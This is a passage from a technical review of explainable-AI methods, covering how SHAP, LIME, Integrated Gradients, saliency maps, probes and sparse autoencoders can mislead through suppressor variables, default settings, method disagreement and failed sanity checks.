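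The scores describe the model correctly, since the model relies on the drift. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with two features and finds that most of the methods studied give the suppressor a non-zero score. In simulations from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP and LIME were among the many methods that attributed importance to suppressors. According to the same paper, it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice, so we don't know how many top-ranked features in published charts are suppressors.

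Suppressors can lead people to the wrong action as well as the wrong belief. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that advice based on a suppressor may be to change a feature that has no effect on the real outcome. Experts may also not expect a suppressor to matter, so a doctor who sees drift at the top of the chart might reject a sound model. One remedy is to test each feature for a statistical association with the outcome and compare the results with the chart. In the example, this test would show that drift and disease are unrelated.

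When a suppressor gets a high attribution score, the model at least uses that feature. But Clark and colleagues found evidence that image attributions can depend surprisingly little on what the model has learned. They re-examined a well-known success in which a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often on pictures from one class than the other. People had taken this as proof that attribution reveals when a model has learned a shortcut.

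The researchers trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their accuracy score (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue.

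The heatmaps barely reflected the watermark's role in training. Researchers used five attribution methods to measure how much importance the watermarked area received compared with the average for the whole picture. When a watermark was present, the area got about twice the average importance, even from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Across the three kinds of training, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or evenly spread in training explained only 2% to 3%.

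Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to salience, meaning bright or sharply contrasting parts of the picture. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, several methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more. Similarly, in a second experiment with 15,000 pictures each of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

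This follows partly from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies gradients by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, pixels with low values can hardly score at all. The study tested only one type of network, with the software's default settings. It also ignored the sign of the scores, so it could not detect whether a watermark counted towards "dog" in one network and "cat" in another. The results don't automatically carry over to tables of data. They do show that a highlighted watermark is very weak evidence that a network of this kind has learned a shortcut, whereas the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence.

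### "The model ignores features that score near zero"

When features are duplicated, as education was in Kaur and colleagues' census data, the way they share the credit depends on the method. Suppose a lender's data contain two identical income columns, each 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and half the applicants have a high income. The model's output equals income, so for a high earner it is 0.5 above average. The scores for the two columns are then:

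| What the model does | Absent values filled in from other applicants | Only combinations that occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the first column only | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Averages the two columns | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues use the first row to argue against the method in the right-hand column, because it gives credit to an input the model never reads. The method in the middle column avoids that mistake, but its scores can still mislead. If a model averages ten identical income inputs, each one scores just 0.05, although the model depends only on income. In the first row, the second input correctly scores zero, but the model still uses all the information in that input, because the first input contains the same information.

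To find out whether a model uses some information, a reader has to consider together all the features that carry it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends scoring groups of features because, as it proves, scoring features one by one fails even for extremely simple functions if the features in a single group are correlated.

A score can also be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews formal criticisms of SHAP that Huang and Marques-Silva have helped to develop since 2023. One of its examples has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1.

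When both features are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, and revealing the first feature raises it to 1. If the second feature is already known, the average is 1.25, and revealing the first feature lowers it to 1. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 in one order and subtracts 0.25 in the other, so its score is 0. The second feature scores 0.25. Yet changing the second feature alone would have no effect on the output, while changing the first alone would raise it to 1.5. A reader who relied on the scores would therefore get the roles of the two features backwards.

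Létoffé and colleagues show that this can also happen with smooth, continuous models. They propose replacing SHAP's value function with one that equals 1 if fixing a group of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the new function gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap at the top) to 1 (identical). Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits.

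The researchers call their scores "corrected", but the disagreement with SHAP doesn't by itself show which ranking is right. SHAP measures how far the known features move the output from its average, and the second feature does move it. Their score measures which features would fix the prediction, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model ignores something. A near-zero SHAP score isn't enough to tell whether it does. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

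### What the scores do support

Defenders of SHAP can accept these examples and reply that the scores correctly answer a narrower question. Janzing and colleagues treat a model as a causal system that we understand completely, because we can set any input by hand and watch the output. They argue that software should fill in absent features from the background data without adjusting them to match the known ones, because setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. A SHAP score computed this way measures how much the output changes, on average, when we set an input to the applicant's value instead of drawing it from the background data. In the job example, model A does rate the applicant 50 points above someone with no years in the job.

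This defence supports causal claims about the model's output, but not about loans or diseases. It is also less helpful for heatmaps, because a heatmap can meet its own definition and still fail to distinguish a network that learned a shortcut from one that did not.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) go further by asking the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others. One of their examples is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, although the data also include the season. Suppose the model predicts ten more rentals for each extra degree. One winter day is 2 degrees colder than the yearly average, though winter days are usually 8 degrees colder. The prediction for that day is therefore 20 rentals below average, and ordinary SHAP attributes all 20 to temperature.

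If the graph shows that season affects temperature, the method of Heskes and colleagues gives season a score of −40 and temperature +20, which makes sense because winter lowers rentals and the day was mild for winter. But if two features with exactly the same data were linked only by a hidden common cause, the scores would be 0 and −20. Since the data and model are the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the graph, which the user has to justify with other evidence. Even with the right graph, the scores explain the predicted number of rentals, and they explain the real number only if the model has also captured how temperature affects people's decision to rent a bike.

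| Claim | Does the score support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature causes the outcome in the world" | No | An experiment, or a study of the outcome with causal assumptions that someone can defend |
| "Changing this feature would change the prediction by this much" | Only in special cases, such as a linear model with a known reference | The model's output when the user enters the changed values |
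| "This feature carries information about the outcome" | No | A test of the association between the feature and the outcome in the data |
| "The model ignores this feature, because its score is near zero" | No | The model's outputs when the user varies the feature, both alone and together with related features |
| "Compared with this background data, this input moved the model's output by this much on average" | Yes, if the software computes the score accurately | A statement of the background data and of how the software handles absent features |

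## How much of an explanation is decided by default settings?

SHAP scores depend partly on which background data is used. Often nobody chooses this data deliberately, because the software has a default.

An example in the package's own documentation, SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, shows how much depends on this choice. It invents 40,000 passengers, loosely based on those of the Titanic. About half are young and about half are female, independently of each other. Everyone who is young or female survives, and every adult man dies. A model learns this rule almost perfectly, so it predicts 1 (certain survival) for a young boy. The example explains this one prediction four times and changes only the background data. The last two columns give the exact scores, worked out by hand:

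| Background data | Young (published) | Not female (published) | Young (exact) | Not female (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training set | 0.385 | −0.145 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Only those who died | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only survivors | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| Young women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row compares the boy with a different group of passengers. The passengers who died were all adult men, and the boy differs from them only in being young, so SHAP attributes the whole difference in prediction to his youth. Young women have the same prediction as the boy, so there is no difference to explain. With the whole training set, being male counts against him, although a young passenger's sex makes no difference to survival. This happens because SHAP averages over both orders of revealing his age and sex, and one of them reveals his sex while his age is still unknown.

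The exact scores for the training set take only a few steps. With nothing known, the average prediction is 0.75, because three of the four equally common kinds of passenger survive. With only his youth known, it is 1. With only his sex known, it is 0.5, because half of all passengers are young. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{young}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 0.5)\bigr] = 0.375, \qquad \phi_{\text{not female}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.5 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = -0.125.$$

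The published scores are slightly different, and with 40,000 passengers chance would almost never produce a gap this large. The scores fit a background of exactly 100 passengers, of whom 47 are young and 29 are adult women, which gives an average prediction of 0.76, as in the published output. The survivors' row also fits a sample of 100, of whom 72 are young. A default setting almost certainly explains this. SHAP's documentation gives a default maximum of 100 background rows, and the package samples from any larger dataset.

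An analyst who passes in this training set therefore gets an explanation based on one in every 400 passengers. The error is small here, since samples of 100 typically shift the second score by about 0.02. The error could matter more for rare groups. If 1% of a bank's customers are farmers, a random sample of 100 customers has a 37% chance of containing none.

Even people who work on SHAP have been unsure when it samples the background data. In 2024 a user complained on the code-hosting site GitHub that TreeExplainer, SHAP's tool for tree models, cut the background to 100 rows whatever they tried. The maintainer CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, replied that "nothing should be subsampled" there. CloseChoice wanted a visible warning, but another reviewer thought sampling probably happens in most runs, so a warning each time would be excessive. According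 to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the package has logged a message about sampling since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, but at the "INFO" level, which Python normally hides.

### The main defaults

Other settings are just as easy to overlook. These are the main ones, with a quick way to check each:

| Setting | Usual default | How a user could check |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: background rows | At most 100 | Compare the chart's starting value with the model's average prediction on all the data |
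| TreeExplainer: dependent features | Depends on whether the code passes in data | Look for a dataset in the line of code that creates the explainer |
| TreeExplainer: units | The model's raw output | Add the scores to the starting value; a total outside 0 to 1 can't be a probability |
| KernelSHAP: feature selection | On | Look for scores of exactly zero |
| LIME: kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Repeat with half and double the width |
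| LIME: altered copies | 5,000 | Repeat with another random seed |
| LIME: binning | Four bands per numerical feature | See whether the chart lists ranges, such as an age band, instead of values |
| Integrated Gradients: baseline | Often all zeros | Ask what an input of zeros would mean |
| Random forest: importance ranking | Impurity, measured on training data | Add a column of random numbers, retrain and see where it ranks |
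| SHAP: global ranking | Average size of the scores | Compare it with a ranking by range |

TreeExplainer has two ways to handle features that depend on one another. The "interventional" method fills in absent features from background data. The "tree-path-dependent" method needs no background data because it follows both branches when the tree splits on an absent feature, weighting each by the number of training examples that went down it.

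SHAP's TreeExplainer uses the interventional method by default if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise, so leaving out one argument in the code changes the method. The current documentation calls this default "auto". Before version 0.47, released in March 2025, SHAP listed the default as "interventional", but it also defaulted to the path-dependent method when no data were passed, so the label changed more than the behaviour. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) had already noted in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that the software used the interventional method whenever practitioners provided reference data. In either version, readers can't tell which method was used from a paper that reports "TreeExplainer with default settings".

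The choice can change the scores a lot. Suppose a different ship carries 40 girls, 10 boys, 10 women and 40 men, so that age and sex are no longer independent, and the same rule decides who survives. One decision tree asks about age first, and another asks about sex first. Both make the same prediction for every passenger. The boy's scores are:

| Method | Young | Not female |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 0.45 | −0.05 |
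| Path-dependent, tree that asks about age first | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about sex first | 0.60 | −0.20 |

With the path-dependent method, the penalty for being male is four times as large in one tree as in the other. The difference arises when the boy's sex is known but his age is not. The first tree then uses the share of young people among all passengers (50%), while the second uses their share among males (20%). An auditor comparing these charts could conclude that one model treats boys worse, although the two models behave identically.

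By default, the same line of TreeExplainer code produces scores in different units for two common kinds of model. It explains the model's raw output, which SHAP's documentation describes as log-odds for XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting package, and as probabilities for random forests from the library scikit-learn. An analyst can ask for probabilities, but only with the interventional method, which requires background data.

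The units can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose one feature raises safe applicants' chance of repayment from 98% to 99.7%, and another raises borderline applicants' chance from 50% to 73%. In log-odds, the first effect is about 2 and the second about 1. In probability, the first is less than 2 percentage points and the second is 23. A lender who cares about borderline applicants would probably want the probability ranking, but XGBoost users get the log-odds ranking unless they change the setting.

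Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, by default selects features using a statistical criterion and can give the rest a score of exactly zero. A zero may therefore mean only that the software dropped the feature from its calculation. Patel turned this selection off because it can also stop the scores from adding up to the prediction.

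### LIME's idea of "nearby"

LIME's kernel width determines how quickly an altered copy's weight falls with its distance from the original. If a model's output rises steeply with income up to a threshold and then levels off, a narrow kernel just below the threshold finds a steep slope, while a wide one averages the steep part with the flat part. The default width in LIME's source code is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, regardless of how sharply the model's output curves near the original.

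LIME also bins numerical features by default. According to its tutorial, it divides each one into quartiles, four bands with equal numbers of people. The score then applies to a band, such as ages 37 to 48, rather than to the person's exact age. Patel found that LIME's simple model fitted the complex one somewhat better with binning on, with a typical R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.62 instead of 0.55. But binning changes the score from a slope, which estimates how the output changes as age rises, to a comparison between people inside the band and people outside it.

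Patel also measured how much LIME's results vary from run to run. The test used 120 people and a random forest trained on the 1994 census data, with binning off and 5,000 copies per explanation. The rank correlation between two runs (1 means the same order) was typically 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features usually stayed the same. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two tools did different amounts of computation. For a reader who only wants the top three features, LIME's randomness seems a minor problem on data like these.

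Analysts often bin features before running an explanation tool, and Patel also tested the effect of this. The most extreme version replaced every age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide bands, so everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2. The model's accuracy score, where 0.5 is guessing, fell only from 0.914 to 0.910. But for 94% of people, the SHAP score for age changed by more than reruns would normally produce, while the predicted class stayed the same. The typical change was about 5% of the total size of all the scores with three bands, and 0.3% with ten.

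Patel adds that the explanations changed because the model really was receiving different ages. The top three features typically stayed the same here too. Routine data preparation is therefore more likely to mislead someone who quotes the size of a score, for instance to tell an applicant how much their age counted, than someone who only lists the top features.

### What zero means

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use all zeros. That baseline represents an applicant aged zero with no income if the columns hold raw values, but an average applicant if an analyst has rescaled each column to average zero.

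Suppose a model adds one point of risk for every year of age, the average applicant is 40, and this applicant is 30. With raw data and a baseline of zero, age scores +30. If the data is rescaled so that the average age becomes zero, age scores −10. A reader would conclude from the +30 that the applicant's age counted against them, and from the −10 that it helped.

For images, zero usually means black, or a mid-grey if the software has subtracted the average colour. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) compares black, white and grey reference images, none of which contains useful information, and reports that the explanations still varied significantly. The paper explains that such settings are hard to choose because explanation methods have no clear measure of which setting is best, whereas people tuning a predictive model can keep the one that predicts best.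 The same difficulty applies to every tool here.

A less serious default is the number of steps, which is how many points the software evaluates the gradient at to approximate the integral. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) gives the default as 50 in Captum, a popular package for neural networks. Users can check whether 50 is enough, because the scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This check can't detect a badly chosen baseline, because the scores add up correctly for any baseline.

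### Rankings for a whole model

Scikit-learn's built-in importance ranking for random forests is based on impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are within a group. Each split in a tree divides people into less mixed groups, and a feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it. Scikit-learn calculates this on the training data, so splits that only fit noise also raise a feature's importance. A yes-or-no column has one place to split, while a column with 1,000 different values has 999 and so has many more chances to look useful by accident. A column of customer ID numbers can therefore rank above a yes-or-no feature that matters.

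By default, SHAP ranks features by the average size of their scores. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* shows that Alibi, another explanation package, does the same. In a model trained on the census data, Okeson and colleagues at Microsoft found that capital gains ranked third, with an average score of 0.73, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had an average score of just 0.43 but were in the top three for 34%. A few people with very large capital gains had pulled up the average for that feature.

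Okeson and colleagues also ranked features in three other ways: by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores), by range without the most extreme 5% of scores at each end, and by how often a feature was in a person's top three. Capital losses ranked eighth in the standard ranking but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Such cases may be data errors or real people whom the model treats very differently, and both are worth investigating.

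Five of the seven developers who compared these rankings with the standard one looked for features whose position changed and tried to work out why. One traced the high position of capital gains to outliers. Another, using a health dataset, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that probably reflects missing or mistyped data. The developers could have found such cases using the charts in the first round, but they had mostly concentrated on the few features at the top of the standard ranking. All seven saw the standard ranking first, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same model a second time.

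### When methods disagree

With this many choices, different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things, but they expected the methods to give the same top features, in much the same order and with the same signs. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. This person would have trusted the model's prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

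Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. They increased the number of random samples until the explanations stabilized, so chance differences between runs can't account for much of what they found. They tested a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. In 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

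The methods disagreed more on text. In a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. That measure is strict, because two lists could share ten words, each shifted by one place, and score zero. But the correlations over all the words were also low, averaging 0.27 between LIME and the other methods and 0.11 between KernelSHAP and the others. For images, agreement depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of a picture, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the picture, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

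Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure how sensitive the output is to a small change. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, and both measure how much a feature contributed compared with a baseline. In the example of the 30-year-old applicant, the gradient for age is +1 and the contribution of age compared with an average applicant is −10, and both are correct. The difference becomes a problem when a chart labels both numbers "importance".

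Newer work finds that even closely related methods can disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data. The three methods showed similar patterns for features such as the size and length of the loan, but didn't always agree on whether a particular range of values raised or lowered the prediction. *GRANITE* (2026) cites research that attributes such conflicts to how methods divide the joint effect of several features and how they treat features that depend on one another. It proposes splitting the data into regions where joint effects and dependence matter less, so that the methods agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that changing the model can also change the SHAP scores, even when the predictions stay the same.

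Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and the method that multiplies gradients by inputs in only 7%. They often gave reasons unrelated to the explanation itself, such as the method's theory, its publication date or its popularity for tabular data. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that reveals a fault in the model will probably look wrong.

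The paper reports that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements between explanations in their own work. This figure is based on only the 14 people who had met the problem and described their response. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the result fits the interviews, and nobody described an established procedure.

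### How often do people change the defaults?

There appears to be no published count of how often analysts change or report these settings. The closest evidence is that all ten developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed used the standard ranking, but this doesn't show how often they changed other settings. The SHAP reviewer's remark that sampling probably happens in most runs was a guess.

Reporting that a study used "the defaults" is not enough to identify its settings, because researchers disagree about what the defaults are. DIANNA, a research package that wraps LIME, makes 5,000 altered copies by default. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, lists 1,000 copies and no binning as its default LIME settings. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) also treats 1,000 copies as the default. For SHAP, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes the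 default background as ten clusters, each standing for a group of similar rows. Patel avoided such summaries because averaging two occupation codes can put a fraction that matches no occupation into the background.

Changing a default does not automatically improve an explanation. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* tested whether other settings would bring SHAP and LIME scores closer to the relationships in the data. Quadrupling the number of background rows made no significant difference for SHAP. More rows give a more precise estimate of the same quantity, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know something else. Being able to change settings also makes manipulation easier, since even a single method has many settings that all lead to different explanations, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out.

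Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that analysts should choose a background based on the question they want to answer, but often choose one because it is convenient or looks representative. To explain why a prediction differs from the model's typical output, Hentschel would use only real cases whose predictions are close to the average. This makes the comparison clear and removes the random sampling, but it doesn't suit every model. In the survival example, the average prediction is 0.75, but every passenger's prediction is practically 0 or 1, so no passenger is close to the average. Hentschel's method would have to accept passengers far from the average, which defeats its purpose.

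The comparison group, or background, should match the question. Someone who asks why the boy lived when others died should compare him with those who died, while someone who asks how he differs from a typical passenger should compare him with everyone. A refused loan applicant who wants to know why other people were approved needs a background of approved applicants rather than a random sample of all customers. Researchers could find out how often analysts make such a choice by searching public code for the lines that create a SHAP explainer, then counting how many pass in a background and recording which one. This would miss most code from banks and hospitals, which they keep private.

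## Which sanity checks do the tools fail, and what does a failure show?

An analyst can choose every setting carefully and still get an explanation that has little to do with what the model learned. A sanity check tests for this by destroying something the explanation should depend on, such as the model's trained weights, and running the tool again. If the explanation barely changes, it wasn't good evidence about what was destroyed.

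### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge-detection filter. They proposed two tests. The weight test goes like this:

1. Make a saliency map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
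3. Work down through the network, layer by layer, until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with a measure such as the rank correlation between pixels.

For the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a second network of the same design on the pictures with their shuffled labels. This network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researcher then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. If a CT scan's map is the same for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

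The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same in the weight test, even when every weight was random. It works like the gradient method but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed.

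For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and a correlation that took signs into account fell to about zero. The outline survives because the method's formula includes the pixel values. Someone who sees a heatmap showing only the sizes of the scores could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

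These results made the weight test popular, and some researchers began using it to decide which methods to discard. Later work found problems with this use. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a typical test photo has one object in the middle. A correct map highlights that object, and an untrained network may well respond to it too, so the maps from the trained and untrained networks can look alike even if the method works.

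Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they put two photos together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. The untrained network's map highlighted both objects, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both produced this difference, so both passed. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

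Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the way researchers compare the maps. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the two maps vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure static don't vary together at all, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A useless method that printed random dots would pass. Gradients in these networks are noisy, and part of their good score may come from the noise.

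Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network filter out the lake behind a fisherman, the upper layers can't respond to it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be dark in both maps. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer leaves much of the output intact.

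Another test blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the prediction collapses. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, though it did worse than both in the weight test. The blurring test also has a weakness, because it produces images unlike any the network has seen.

The argument about lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps also stayed largely the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network, including those layers. Yona and Greenfeld's objection does cover that case, but it defends the method in general more than any particular map. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map of an ordinary photo, a viewer can't use that map to tell what the network learned, even if the method would do better on a photo with two objects.

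*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome can also depend on how the researcher draws the random weights. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the maps barely reflected what the networks had learned. Most of these disputes don't apply to that experiment because all its networks were trained on real labels.

### Probes on arbitrary labels

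A probe that scores 97% sounds impressive, but a flexible probe may have memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to find out. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations, choosing from 45 tags. The researcher gives every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be number 17. Then the researcher trains the same kind of probe on these arbitrary tags. No rule of grammar can help it, so it has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

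$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe could learn almost any set of tags, although the first column of figures alone makes the probes look equally good. On a harder task, finding which word another word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better on arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

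Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes low selectivity to mean that we can't tell what the probe has exploited. Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing. The survey treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is reasonable for a simple probe, but the measure has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored 74% on arbitrary tags and about 94% on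 real ones, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a score on arbitrary tags comes from the probe alone. To learn these tags, a probe needs the word's identity, which it gets from the activations.

The control also has to account for the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when pasted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. On an accuracy score where 0.5 is guessing, probes trained on the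 real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Someone building a probe for deceptive answers would need a similar control if the deceptive examples were longer than the honest ones.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that a probe can detect a property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, even when it doesn't help with the model's task. Probes performed about as well on models that didn't need the property as on models that did. This remained true when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so the information did not come only from pretrained representations.

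The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Edits such as activation patching test this more directly, but an unchanged output is hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still holds a copy of the input. A researcher who tests the units one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither, although its output depends entirely on the pair.

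### Sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder usually comes with a score for how good its feature labels are. To test a label, a language model is given only that label and predicts which words or passages activate the feature. The label gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how well the features of a random network score. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions and scored 100 features from each. In many settings the scores were similar, especially in the larger models. In another version, they gave every occurrence of a word fresh random noise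 as its input, and the scores fell to about chance.

That last result suggests that the scores come from the input. A random network still receives the same input each time the word "serendipitous" appears, so a feature can respond to that word and get an accurate label that doesn't depend on training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things. In the random networks, most features were active on only one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that a high average label score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from them.

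Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They either fixed each feature's direction at random, fixed at random the pattern that activates it, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These are results for one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B:

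| Autoencoder | Variation in activations reproduced | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

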